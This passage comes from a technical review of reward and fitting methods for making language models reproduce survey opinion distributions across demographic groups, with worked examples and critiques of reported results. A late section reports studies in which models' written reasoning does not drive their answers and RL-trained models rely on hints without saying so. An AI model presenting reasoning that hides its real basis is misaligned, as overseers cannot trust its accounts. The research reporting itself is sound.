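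new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × share among the new answers.

The trainer needs these estimates because each batch has only 16 prompts drawn from 174 questions, so two members of the same group rarely answer the same question in one batch.

After the update, the trainer picks one of the respondent's groups at random and scores all eight rollouts against it. If the options have no order, the reward for an answer is its survey share in that group minus the running estimate. This is half the witness advantage, except that the model's share comes from the running estimate rather than the other rollouts. If the options are ordered, the trainer compares cumulative shares, and the reward for an answer is the sum of the gaps from that option upwards.

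Suppose the group's survey shares on the prices question are (0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.30) and the model's estimated shares are (0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.15). Subtracting the model's running totals from the group's gives gaps of +0.05, +0.15, −0.15 and 0.

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered options | +0.05 | +0.10 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Ordered options | +0.05 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.00 |

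In the ordered version, B and D get the same reward because moving an answer one step away from C improves the fit equally in either direction. The ordered reward follows the slope of the ranked probability score, which sums the squared gaps between running totals.

DVR adds two other terms, one for accuracy and one for format. An answer that matches the respondent's own earns 1, and output in the required format earns 0.1. An unreadable answer loses 0.5 on the accuracy term and 1 on the distribution term.

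Giving accuracy the same weight as the distribution distorts the model's answer distribution. On an unordered question where the attributes don't help predict a person's answer, the accuracy reward averages p(y), the survey share, and the distribution reward is p(y) − π(y), where π(y) is the model's share. The total is 2p(y) − π(y), the formula from the previous section that led to (0, 0.13, 0.53, 0.33) on the prices question. So even with perfect estimates, the model would overuse C and stop answering A.

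The conflict is weaker when attributes predict answers, as with the renters and owners earlier. However, the model can then reach the right group totals while giving the same answer every time for any one person.

### Does the group-mean bias matter here?

This bias probably has little effect in DVR, though nobody has tested it. The bias arises when one rollout's answer lowers the reward of other rollouts with the same answer, and in DVR the current answers make up only a fifth of the running estimate. If one respondent in the batch belongs to the group, and the model treats all members alike, subtracting the mean of eight rollouts turns the distribution reward into p(y) − 0.95π(y). This change alone would move the end point on the prices question to about (0.092, 0.197, 0.408, 0.303), less than one percentage point from the survey on every option. The calculation leaves out GRPO's division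 by the standard deviation, which DVR keeps.

The paper points out a different problem with comparing rollouts within a group. If all eight rollouts give the same answer, their rewards are usually identical and every advantage is zero. A model that has settled on one answer per profile therefore gets no correction, however far its group frequencies are from the survey's.

The running estimates are also noisy. With an update rate of 0.2, each is about as precise as an average over nine respondents, which is effectively nine answers if the model always gives the same answer for a given respondent.

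### The OpinionQA experiment

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 169,125 answers to 174 questions from two waves of Pew's panel. They tested it on the same questions with other respondents ("seen questions") and on 65 questions from a later wave ("unseen questions"). The later wave comes from the same panel, so some of its respondents may also appear in the training data. Because the targets don't use survey weights, they describe the panel rather than the American public.

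The main comparison is with a model trained on the accuracy and format rewards alone. Both models started from the same checkpoint, which had learned to imitate Qwen's own rationales that led to the respondent's recorded answer. The table also includes the untrained model, supervised fitting with a forward KL loss, and a "blind" predictor that ignores demographics and draws every respondent's answer from the overall distribution for the question. On unseen questions, the blind predictor uses the test wave's own results, so no real forecaster could match it.

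| | Accuracy, seen (%) | JSD, seen | DPC, seen | Accuracy, unseen (%) | JSD, unseen | DPC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind predictor | 46.41 | 0.0071 | −0.001 | 51.32 | 0.0062 | 0.012 |
| Untrained model | 39.85 | 0.1688 | 0.218 | 51.45 | 0.1198 | 0.231 |
| Supervised fitting | 47.16 | 0.0075 | 0.077 | 45.88 | 0.0309 | 0.062 |
| Accuracy reward | 51.56 | 0.1036 | 0.301 | 53.50 | 0.1030 | 0.310 |
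| DVR | 52.39 | 0.0679 | 0.329 | 53.08 | 0.0879 | 0.328 |

DVR's JSD was 34.5% lower than the accuracy reward's on seen questions and 14.6% lower on unseen ones, with about the same accuracy. It was lower in every training run, in all 55 demographic groups on seen questions, and in all 54 groups with data on unseen ones. The JSD uses natural logarithms and is averaged over all question-group pairs. The results for the three trained methods are averages of three training runs.

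Accuracy is harder to interpret because the table doesn't include a predictor that always gives the most common answer. Such a predictor would beat the blind predictor, which samples its answers, just as always answering C beat sampling on the prices question. Some or all of the trained models' lead over the blind predictor could come from favoring the most common answer.

### Measuring whether groups differ in the right direction

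The last measure in the table, distinctive profile correlation (DPC), tests whether the model's groups differ from one another as the survey's groups do. For every group, question and option, the researchers subtract the option's overall share of the model's answers from its share in that group. They do the same for the survey's answers, then correlate the two sets of differences. The method comes from psychology. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, a study of couples, explains that two people's profiles can correlate strongly just because both resemble the average person's, so the average has to be subtracted first.

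In the example of the two groups, the survey's differences from the national share are +30 and −30 points. A model that answers 50% for both groups has no differences, so it shows no correlation apart from sampling noise. A model that answers 55% and 45% has a correlation of 1, even though its differences are only a sixth of the true size. A model that answers 100% and 0% also has a correlation of 1. DPC measures direction but not size. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) also reports the slope from regressing the model's differences on the survey's. The slope would be 0.17 for the 55/45 model and 1.67 for the 100/0 model. No such slope is available for DVR, so its group differences could be much too small or much too large.

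### Two baselines with a very low JSD

The blind predictor has a JSD of 0.0071 on seen questions, about a tenth of DVR's 0.0679. Its JSD is this low because most groups are fairly close to the national average on most questions, and JSD penalizes small errors lightly. On a two-option question with an even split, a JSD of 0.0071 corresponds to an error of 12 percentage points, and 0.0679 to an error of 34. A predictor can therefore have a low average JSD without capturing any differences between groups. DVR captures something of those differences, but its predicted answer shares are often far off.

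Supervised fitting also appears to capture almost none of the differences between groups, with a JSD of 0.0075 and a DPC of 0.077. The untrained model's DPC was 0.218, so fitting seems to have removed group differences that the model already captured.

The fitting setup probably explains much of this. Each training prompt lists all of a person's attributes, but the target is the answer distribution of one of the person's groups, chosen at random. The model therefore does best by predicting the average over all these groups. Suppose only party matters, and 80% of Republicans are in favour, compared with 50% of every other group the person belongs to. For a Republican with thirteen groups, the average target is (0.80 + 12 × 0.50) / 13, or about 52%, so the 30-point difference shrinks to about two points. DVR also picks a group at random, but it compares group totals, so it keeps adjusting the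 model's answers for Republicans until their total is right.

In the SubPOP experiments of Suh and colleagues, each prompt named only the group whose distribution was the target, which avoids this dilution. The low DPC is therefore weak evidence against supervised fitting in general. The paper notes that the fitted model also differs from the others in its starting point, prompt and training schedule.

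Supervised fitting is better for forecasting how the public will divide over a new question, with a JSD on unseen questions of 0.0309 against DVR's 0.0879. DVR is better for predicting which groups will be more favourable than others, though the accuracy reward is nearly as good. On seen questions, the accuracy reward raised DPC from the untrained model's 0.218 to 0.301, and the distribution reward added only 0.028 more. None of these models seems good enough for a synthetic dataset in which both the shares and the differences between groups have to be right.

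*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) argues for checking each group's mean against the survey, and then the difference between the groups. It also argues for comparing simulated respondents with a direct estimate of the population, because agreement with published totals isn't enough to distinguish the two.

DVR raised DPC in 36 of the 55 groups on seen questions and in 35 of 54 on unseen ones, but lowered it in all four age groups on unseen questions. The best example in the paper is a question on how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. Among the people surveyed, 52% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans said "a great deal". The accuracy-trained model reversed the order, giving 46% for Democrats and 50% for Republicans, while DVR gave 51% and 25%. But the researchers selected this question, and the model figures come from 33 Democrats and 31 Republicans.

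### Matching the effect of one attribute

*ACE-Align* trains the model on differences between groups. It compares two personas that are identical except for one attribute, such as an urban and a rural version of a married, college-educated German man. If 40% of the urban respondents and 55% of the rural ones agree with a statement, the effect of living in a rural area is +15 points, and the model learns to shift its answers by that much. When the answer options are ordered, the loss compares the survey's shift with the model's shift in the cumulative share of answers up to each option. The second stage of Huang and colleagues' method similarly learns from pairs of groups.

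A model that moves from 10% to 25% may shift by the right amount even though both percentages are wrong. To prevent this, another loss raises the probability of each persona's most common answer. Training uses this "anchor" loss in the first pass through the data and the effect loss in the second. Both are supervised losses on the option probabilities, so ACE-Align doesn't use a reward. The paper does test two rewards as baselines.

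Using full combinations of attributes is feasible because there are only four attributes (gender, education, residence and marital status), each with two values. That makes 16 personas per country, for surveys of about 1,000 to 2,600 people. Differences between the smaller personas are still noisy, since the method includes any pair with at least ten respondents each. With ten people on each side, the standard error of a difference can reach 22 percentage points. The effects are also associations in survey data, as stated in the paper, and don't show that moving to the countryside changes anybody's opinions.

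The researchers trained on the World Values Survey and tested on another international survey, the ISSP, for eleven countries and on held-out World Values Survey data for three African countries. The score is 100 × (1 − normalized Wasserstein distance), averaged over the 14 countries, for personas with one or four attributes specified.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, one attribute | Llama-3.1-8B, four | Qwen3-8B, one attribute | Qwen3-8B, four |
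|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 81.25 | 80.60 | 78.33 | 79.00 |
| PPO, survey share as reward | 80.42 | 80.15 | 76.16 | 76.75 |
| GRPO, log-ratio reward | 83.85 | 82.81 | 77.90 | 78.55 |
| Supervised fitting (SimLLM) | 84.49 | 83.79 | not tested | not tested |
| Anchor loss only | 80.30 | 79.33 | 79.51 | 79.02 |
| Effect loss only | 82.68 | 82.36 | 82.11 | 81.29 |
| ACE-Align | 85.87 | 85.42 | 83.54 | 83.05 |

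The survey-share reward made both models worse, as one would expect from a reward that favors the most common answer. The GRPO baseline uses the log-ratio reward discussed earlier. To keep this reward finite, the trainer adds half a count to every option and limits the reward to between −2 and 2. It raised Llama's score by more than two points but slightly lowered Qwen's. It did especially well in Ethiopia, where Llama scored 85.15 on personas with two attributes, compared with 79.19 for ACE-Align.

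On Llama, ACE-Align leads the GRPO reward and supervised fitting by 1.4 to 2.6 points. After correction for the paper's 36 comparisons, these leads are not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.058 to 0.084), though its leads over the other methods clearly are. The Llama results are therefore at best suggestive evidence that matching effects works better than a frequency reward or ordinary fitting. On Qwen, ACE-Align leads the GRPO reward by a larger 4.5 to 5.6 points, but there is no comparison with SimLLM.

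These scores measure how close each persona's distribution is to the survey's, which isn't quite what the method optimises. A separate analysis compares the model's attribute effects with the survey's and classifies each as in the wrong direction, too large, too small or within a tolerance. For the United States, training increased the share within the tolerance at every tolerance level plotted. The gap in scores between richer and poorer countries also shrank, from 2.53 to 0.85 points on the ISSP.

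### One answer for several groups

DVR and ACE-Align both tell the model whom it is answering for, but *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) does not. Its prompt asks how "a typical group" would answer, and the model writes a single distribution. Each group scores that distribution against its own target, and the trainer must combine the scores into one reward for PPO.

Suppose support for a policy is 80% in two countries and 20% in a third, and the reward is one minus the total variation distance. If the model answers 80% for all three, it earns 1, 1 and 0.40, an average of 0.80. If it answers 50%, it earns 0.70 for each, which lowers the average but raises the lowest reward. Training on the average reward therefore favours answering 80%, while training on the lowest reward favours 50%.

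APPA counts every group but gives more weight to those whose rewards have been low so far. The trainer keeps a running average of each group's reward, h, and gives the group a weight proportional to exp((1 − h) / 0.1). The combined reward is the logarithm of the average of exp(weight × reward) over the groups. If one group's running average and current reward are both 0.9 and another's are both 0.7, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and a small improvement for the second group raises the combined reward about twelve times as much as the same improvement for the first. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, APPA reduces to a plain average.

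The table gives the average score over groups, followed by the score of the worst-off group. GlobalOpinionQA scores are one minus the JSD, and OpinionQA scores are one minus the normalized Wasserstein distance.

| | Average reward | Lowest reward | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
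| GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| OpinionQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| OpinionQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |

APPA has the best scores in all five rows, except for Qwen's average on OpinionQA, where it scored 0.780 and training on the lowest reward scored 0.823. The abstract's "up to 28%" improvement for the worst-off group comes from a task in which the model ranks the options. For written distributions, the improvements over average rewards in the table range from 2% to 15%. The results don't include repeated training runs, which matters because many of the differences are only two or three hundredths.

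A bigger problem is that the targets are all predictions. Many questions have no answers from many countries, so Srewa and colleagues filled the gaps with PluralLLM, a small model that predicts a group's answers from a few examples. They used its predictions as the targets for all groups and questions, both in training and in the final scores. If PluralLLM makes groups look more alike than they are, a single answer will appear to serve them all well, and the scores won't show the mistake.

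Even with perfect targets, APPA wouldn't preserve differences between groups, since every group gets the same distribution. It determines whose opinions this compromise should be closest to. The designer of a chat model may want this, but it doesn't help predict how Nigerians and Germans differ.

### Links between questions

A model can also match a group's share of each answer on every question and still get the combinations of answers wrong. Suppose half of a population supports two policies and the other half supports neither. A model that answers Yes to each question half the time, independently, matches the real share on both. But a quarter of its simulated people support only the first policy, which nobody in the population does.

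*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested the small model Phi-3-mini for this kind of failure. The study compared two ways of making the model answer like ten demographic groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. One was a prompt that assigns a persona, and the other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group. For each pair of World Values Survey questions, the researchers calculated whether groups that score high on one also score high on the other. They then compared these correlations with the survey's.

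| | Correlation with the survey's pattern | Typical error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompt | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Survey with the links destroyed | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| One half of the survey against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 |

OpinionGPT was closer than the persona prompt to the survey's answer distributions in eight of the ten groups, but it reproduced the links between questions less well, so a better fit on single questions doesn't guarantee better links between them. When the researchers combined questions into twelve broad topics, OpinionGPT's correlation with the survey's pattern of links fell to −0.018, while the persona prompt's rose to 0.240. Both are still very far from the survey's pattern.

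Williams and colleagues calculated the correlations from the average answers of ten overlapping groups, so the correlations don't show whether the same individuals hold both opinions. They also used only one small model and did no survey-based training, with or without rewards. DVR probably wouldn't do much better, because it also scores each question separately and, according to its paper, doesn't guarantee the links between questions.

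Simulated people can also be too consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats excessive correlation between answers as the main fault to correct. It also cites Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's finding that a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model of how variables vary together, matches the best simulated respondents without using a language model.

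Williams and colleagues suggest having the model answer a whole questionnaire in order, with each answer depending on the earlier ones. A reward could then compare how often each pair of answers occurs in the model's responses and in the survey, much as DVR does for single answers. But two questions with four options each have 16 possible pairs of answers, and dividing those by demographic group would again leave cells with very few respondents.

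## Does rewarding an intermediate step improve the predicted distribution?

Links between questions can also help a model forecast answers to a question it has never seen. If people who disapprove of divorce tend to give certain answers about family life, then old survey answers give some information about new ones. *Evidence-based Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents Evi-DA, a method in which the model works out this information by describing the values of the people likely to choose each option, then predicts the answer distribution. Training rewards both the intermediate description and the final distribution.

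The published results don't show whether rewarding an intermediate step improves the predicted distribution. Forecasts improved slightly on average after training, but no experiment separates the effect of the intermediate reward from that of the other rewards. An intermediate reward could help in principle, because a score for the final distribution gives the model little information about where its reasoning went wrong.

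### Eight value dimensions

Evi-DA describes people with an index that the political scientist Christian Welzel built from the World Values Survey. The index has eight dimensions. The first four make up "secular values" and the last four "emancipative values".

| Dimension | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|
| Defiance | Less deference to authority and tradition |
| Disbelief | Less religious |
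| Relativism | Less absolute moral views |
| Scepticism | More doubt about traditional state institutions |
| Autonomy | Prefers children to learn independence and imagination over obedience |
| Equality | Supports gender equality |
| Choice | Accepts divorce, abortion and homosexuality |
| Voice | Supports free speech and people having a say |

Each respondent gets a score from 0 to 1 on each dimension, calculated from their survey answers. The index's documentation, *Constructing Indices for Secular and Emancipative Values*, refers to Welzel's book *Freedom Rising* for tests of whether the measures are reliable and valid across cultures. Not everyone accepts that answers are comparable between countries, and *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) cites Alemán and Woods (2016) on this problem.

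### From a question to a forecast

The input is a country and a multiple-choice question. A retrieval program finds the ten World Values Survey items most similar to the question's text and drops any that too few people in the country answered. Each retrieved item comes with the country's answer distribution and a description of the people who chose each option.

That description has eight labels, one for each dimension. The program sets each label by averaging that dimension's scores across the people in the country who chose the option. An average below 0.33 becomes "low", one from 0.33 up to 0.67 becomes "medium", and anything higher becomes "high".

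The model then answers two prompts. The first contains the retrieved items and an instruction to give each option of the new question eight labels. The second contains the same items plus those labels, and an instruction to write out a distribution, leaning towards options whose labels match the country's overall profile.

For training, the program hides one World Values Survey item and treats it as the new question. The survey supplies the correct distribution. It also supplies the correct labels without hand annotation, because the people who chose each option have scores on all eight dimensions.

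### Scoring one question

The reward is

0.25 × label accuracy + 0.45 × (1 − JSD) + 0.15 × valid labels format + 0.15 × valid distribution format.

Label accuracy is the share of labels that exactly match the survey's. The last two terms are each 1 if a program can read the relevant output and it is in the required form, and 0 otherwise. GRPO uses 16 rollouts per group and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04.

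Suppose a hidden survey item is "Is it acceptable for elderly parents to live in a care home if their children could look after them?", with the options A (always), B (sometimes) and C (never). The answer distribution in the target country is (0.20, 0.50, 0.30). The retrieved evidence might include an item on whether adult children have a duty to care for their parents.

With three options and eight dimensions, the model has to write 24 labels. For the people who answer "never", it might write "low" for Defiance, Disbelief and Choice, and "medium" for the rest. If those people's average Choice score is 0.36, just over the threshold for "medium", the model loses the point for Choice, just as it would if it had written "high".

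In an invented example, one rollout gets 20 labels right but greatly overestimates how many people say "never", while another gets 16 labels right and reproduces the survey's distribution exactly.

| Rollout | Labels right | Written distribution | Label term | Distribution term | Format terms | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 24 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.208 | 0.420 | 0.30 | 0.928 |
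| 2 | 16 of 24 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.167 | 0.450 | 0.30 | 0.917 |

The rollout with the worse forecast gets the higher reward. Its distribution has a total variation distance of 0.30 from the survey, but the JSD is only 0.067, so the error lowers the reward by 0.45 × 0.067, or 0.030. Each wrong label lowers it by 0.25 / 24, or about 0.010. Putting 30% of the population on the wrong options therefore lowers the reward about as much as three wrong labels do.

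The distribution has almost twice the weight of the labels, but because JSD's scale is small, the labels can easily matter more in practice. A designer who mainly wants accurate distributions could replace JSD with total variation or give the labels a much smaller weight.

### What can the labels tell the model?

The labels describe who chooses an option, and the forecast has to state how many people choose it. The two are related through the country's average. Take a simpler version of the care-home question with two options, "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Suppose the average Choice score is 0.60 among people who say "acceptable", 0.35 among people who say "unacceptable", and 0.45 among everybody. If p is the share who say "acceptable", then

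0.60p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.45,

and p must be 0.40. Eight dimensions give eight equations of this kind, which would normally be more than enough for a question with a few options. So the intermediate step is a sensible idea: somebody who knew the exact averages could calculate the distribution.

The labels discard most of this information. All three averages in the example fall between 0.33 and 0.67, so the label is "medium" for both options and for the country. Pham, Qu and colleagues chose coarse labels because exact scores are often too noisy to be useful in a prompt. That is reasonable, but a model that gets every label right may still have very little information about the shares.

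Coarse labels may also be easy to guess. Averages over many people vary less than individual scores, so in a given country most options probably get the same label on a given dimension. The model could copy the usual label from the retrieved items and often be right. Items about divorce or abortion are easier still, because the answers to them help determine the Choice score. The paper doesn't compare label accuracy with that of a baseline that always gives the country's usual label, so an accuracy of 80% or 90% is hard to interpret.

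### Results with and without GRPO

Pham, Qu and colleagues tested six models on two sets of questions. The 2,203 "in-domain" questions are the Pew part of GlobalOpinionQA. They excluded the World Values Survey part, which overlaps with the training data. The other 200 questions come from Pew and YouGov surveys released in 2025 and were chosen to cover topics that the World Values Survey doesn't, such as technology, cuisine and music. The table gives the mean JSD, where lower is better. In the "written distribution" rows, models were asked for percentages without retrieved evidence or value labels. The "KL fitting" rows use the supervised method of Cao and colleagues.

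| | Llama3-8B | Ministral-8B | Ministral-14B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In-domain questions** | | | | | | | |
| Written distribution | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| KL fitting | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Evi-DA without GRPO | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Evi-DA with GRPO | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
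| **Newer questions** | | | | | | | |
| Written distribution | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| KL fitting | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Evi-DA without GRPO | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Evi-DA with GRPO | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

On the newer questions, nearly all of the improvement came before any training. Adding the evidence and the value step to the prompt lowered the average JSD from 0.36 to 0.24. GRPO then lowered it to 0.23, though two of the six models got worse. The average change from GRPO (about 0.013) is smaller than its standard error across the six models (about 0.018), so the true effect could easily be zero.

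GRPO helped more on the in-domain questions, where the average fell from 0.18 to 0.16 and only Ministral-14B got worse. Without GRPO, Evi-DA tied with the best competing method, Modular Pluralism, which averages the forecasts of several language-model agents. The "up to 44%" improvement in the abstract is relative to raw option-token probabilities, the weakest method in the comparison.

GRPO hurt Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B on newer questions. Pham, Qu and colleagues suggest that these models reason less well and so predict the value labels less accurately. That may be true, but the paper reports label accuracy only for Qwen3-32B. Ministral-8B, which is about the same size as those two models, improved on both sets.

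An even split over the options is missing from the baselines, as it was from the test of Team-GRPO. On a two-option question where people divide 90 to 10, it has a JSD of 0.147, which is lower than Evi-DA's average on either set, though it would do worse with many options and one clear favourite. (This assumes that the published figures are divergences, as the paper states, and not their square roots.)

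### Compared with supervised fitting

Trained Evi-DA has a lower average JSD than KL fitting, by 0.08 in-domain and 0.07 on the newer questions. But Evi-DA also received up to ten related questions with the target country's answers, while the fitted models received no retrieved evidence, so the comparison is a better test of evidence than of rewards.

KL fitting improved more on its starting point than GRPO did. It improved all six models on both sets of questions, lowering the average JSD from 0.29 to 0.24 in-domain and from 0.39 to 0.30 on the newer questions. GRPO improved nine of the twelve cases, and by less on average, though it started from better predictions and so had less room to improve. For Llama3-8B on the newer questions, the KL-fitted model reached a JSD of 0.18 without any evidence, compared with 0.28 for Evi-DA after GRPO.

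The paper leaves out an obvious experiment, which is to fit a model with the KL loss on prompts that contain the retrieved evidence. This would take little compute and might well beat every result in the table.

### What the ablations leave out

Pham, Qu and colleagues tested Evi-DA on the newer questions with either the value step or the evidence removed. They mention only prompting when describing these two versions, so the right comparison is probably the untrained version of Evi-DA. The plain written distribution, which has neither component, provides the fourth case.

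| Mean JSD, newer questions | No survey evidence | Survey evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No value step | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Value step | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The paper reports an average of 0.40 for evidence without the value step, but the six models' scores (0.29, 0.45, 0.38, 0.21, 0.36 and 0.33) average 0.34. Either the average or one of the scores must be wrong. If the correct average is 0.34, removing the value step still makes the forecasts worse for all six models, but by about 0.10 on average instead of 0.16.

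Value labels without evidence make the forecasts worse. This makes some sense, because a label like "high on Disbelief" is of little use to a model that doesn't know how religious the country is. More surprisingly, the evidence (the country's real answers to ten related questions) improves the forecasts only slightly without value labels.

These ablations test whether the value step belongs in the prompt, not whether training should reward it. Testing the reward would require another GRPO run with the weight on label accuracy set to zero and everything else unchanged, and the paper reports no such run. The label reward could account for all of GRPO's small improvement. It could equally be limiting that improvement, since it can favour the worse forecast, as it does in the invented pair of rollouts.

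### Did training reduce cultural bias?

The paper lists reduced cultural bias among the effects its rewards encourage, and the abstract of the July 2026 version, *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift*, keeps the claim. The reward formula has no term for bias. It does not compare countries or give extra weight to those the model predicts badly, whereas APPA does give extra weight to badly predicted groups, so any reduction in bias would have to be a side effect of better forecasts.

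The evidence is a breakdown by country for Qwen3-32B, the model that did best on the newer questions.

| | America | Germany | France | China | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy without GRPO | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Label accuracy with GRPO | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| JSD without GRPO | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| JSD with GRPO | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

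Forecasts improved for all five countries, but the JSD gap between America and Vietnam barely moved, from 0.20 to 0.19. The gap grew in relative terms, with Vietnam's JSD rising from 1.9 times America's before training to 2.6 times after. Only the gap in label accuracy narrowed much, from 15 percentage points to 9.

The paper reports label accuracies for the newer questions but doesn't explain what the labels were checked against. The people who answered those questions for Pew and YouGov have no Welzel scores, so the method the paper describes for finding the correct labels can't work. The paper itself gives the lack of clear value annotations as the reason for not training on Pew data.

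### Does the forecast depend on the labels?

Even if training makes the labels more accurate, the forecast might not depend on them. Evi-DA's second prompt repeats all the retrieved evidence, so the model can forecast directly from the evidence and ignore what it wrote about values. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this a prompt-to-answer shortcut. The paper counts written reasoning as necessary only if changing the reasoning changes the answer, because reasoning can agree perfectly with an answer that the model reached some other way.

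The country figures give a reason to doubt that better labels caused the better forecasts. Label accuracy rose by 2 points for Germany and 11 for Vietnam, yet their JSDs fell by almost the same amount, 0.11 and 0.12. If better labels were the cause, Vietnam's JSD should have fallen far more than Germany's. However, five countries and one model are too few to settle the question.

Editing the labels would directly test whether the model uses them. This is easy in Evi-DA because a program pastes the labels into the second prompt and could paste in different ones. In the care-home question, the experimenter could keep the evidence fixed, swap the labels on "always" and "never", and ask for the distribution again. A model that uses the labels should move probability between the two options. Because outputs vary anyway, the experimenter would need to compare this shift with the shift from a rewording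 that keeps the meaning, such as "strong" instead of "high". Pasting in the survey's correct labels would be even more informative, because it would show how much the forecasts could improve if the label reward worked perfectly.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on four non-survey tasks where the intermediate step completely determines the answer. In one, the model fills in a true-or-false checklist for a chemistry student's answer and then gives the grade the checklist implies. In another, it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim and then gives a verdict. The researchers changed entries in these lists, left the original input alone, and checked whether the final answer changed accordingly.

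Across twelve models, the answers often matched the models' own intermediate steps but did not change to match edited ones. On fact-checking, the verdict matched the model's own list in about 72% of cases, but matched both before and after the list was edited in only 49%. The gap between these two rates was about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. It was most extreme for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, on predicting the output of a short computer program. Its answers matched its own step-by-step trace 74% of the time, but this fell to 16% when they also had to match an edited trace. The model evidently worked out the answer from the program itself.

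Part of the gap came from the difficulty of calculating the answer. When the models passed the edited list to a tool that did the calculation, the gap mostly shrank to below 3 points. On the programming task, however, Somov and colleagues conclude that the capable models had been bypassing the trace, since requiring them to pass it to the tool removed that shortcut.

In their experiment most relevant to rewards, they trained models on pairs of responses to prefer the one that followed an edited step over the one that ignored it. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of chemistry grades that passed both checks from 52% to 73%. On fact-checking, the same training raised the model's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its agreement with its own list from 72% to 93%, but the share that also survived an edit went from 31% to 29%. A model can evidently become much more accurate, and look much more consistent,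 without relying more on the intermediate step. If this can happen under training designed to create reliance, it can surely happen under Evi-DA's reward, which gives no credit for reliance.

Experiments on free-form reasoning suggest the same thing. In a common test, researchers put a hint at the answer in the prompt and check whether a model that follows the hint says so. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time when they relied on it. Other researchers have cut reasoning short, put mistakes into it or paraphrased it. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), this work shows that the answer depends on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

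Part of this variation seems to come from whether the model needs the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model couldn't do the task without it, and another in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. Either could be true of Evi-DA. Forecasting how Vietnamese people feel about a new technology is hard, and the forecasts got worse without the value step, which suggests that the model benefits from it. But removing the whole step can't show whether the model uses the content of the labels or benefits from going over the evidence a second time.

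A program could also force the forecast to depend on the values. The model would predict average scores for each option, and the program would solve the equations from the care-home example for the shares. But small errors in the averages cause large errors in the shares. If the model predicted 0.55 instead of 0.60 for the people who say "acceptable", the calculated share would rise from 40% to 50%.

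### When values are the goal

In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) also build a reward from values in the World Values Survey, but they use the values to judge the model's final answer. They selected 62 questions on which countries' most common answers differ and turned each country's most common answer into a statement. One Turkish statement is that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time. During training, the model answers open questions in free text, and GPT-4o-mini compares each response with the statements on the most closely related theme. A response earns 1 if it supports at least one statement, −1 if it contradicts any of them, and 0 if it is unrelated or evasive.

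This reward ignores disagreement within a country. If 52% of people agree that work should come first and 48% disagree, the statement records only the agreement, and a response that disagrees gets −1. Because the reward favors the most common answer, in theory it should lead to mode collapse.

Yet training moved the model's answer distributions closer to the survey's. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO for nine countries and compared it with a model trained to imitate example answers. The table shows their scores, calculated as 100 × (1 − JSD) and averaged over the countries.

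| | One model per country | One model for all countries |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Imitation | 75.9 | 79.5 |
| CultureRL | 79.5 | 82.8 |

This is possible because a model can get closer to a distribution without learning its spread. In the prices question, a model that always answers "not at all worried" scores 24 on this measure, while one that always answers "fairly worried", the most common answer, scores 60. Neither model varies its answers, so the second scores higher only because it picks a better option. The statements also come from the same survey as the test, so CultureRL may have learned the most common answers to some of the test questions.

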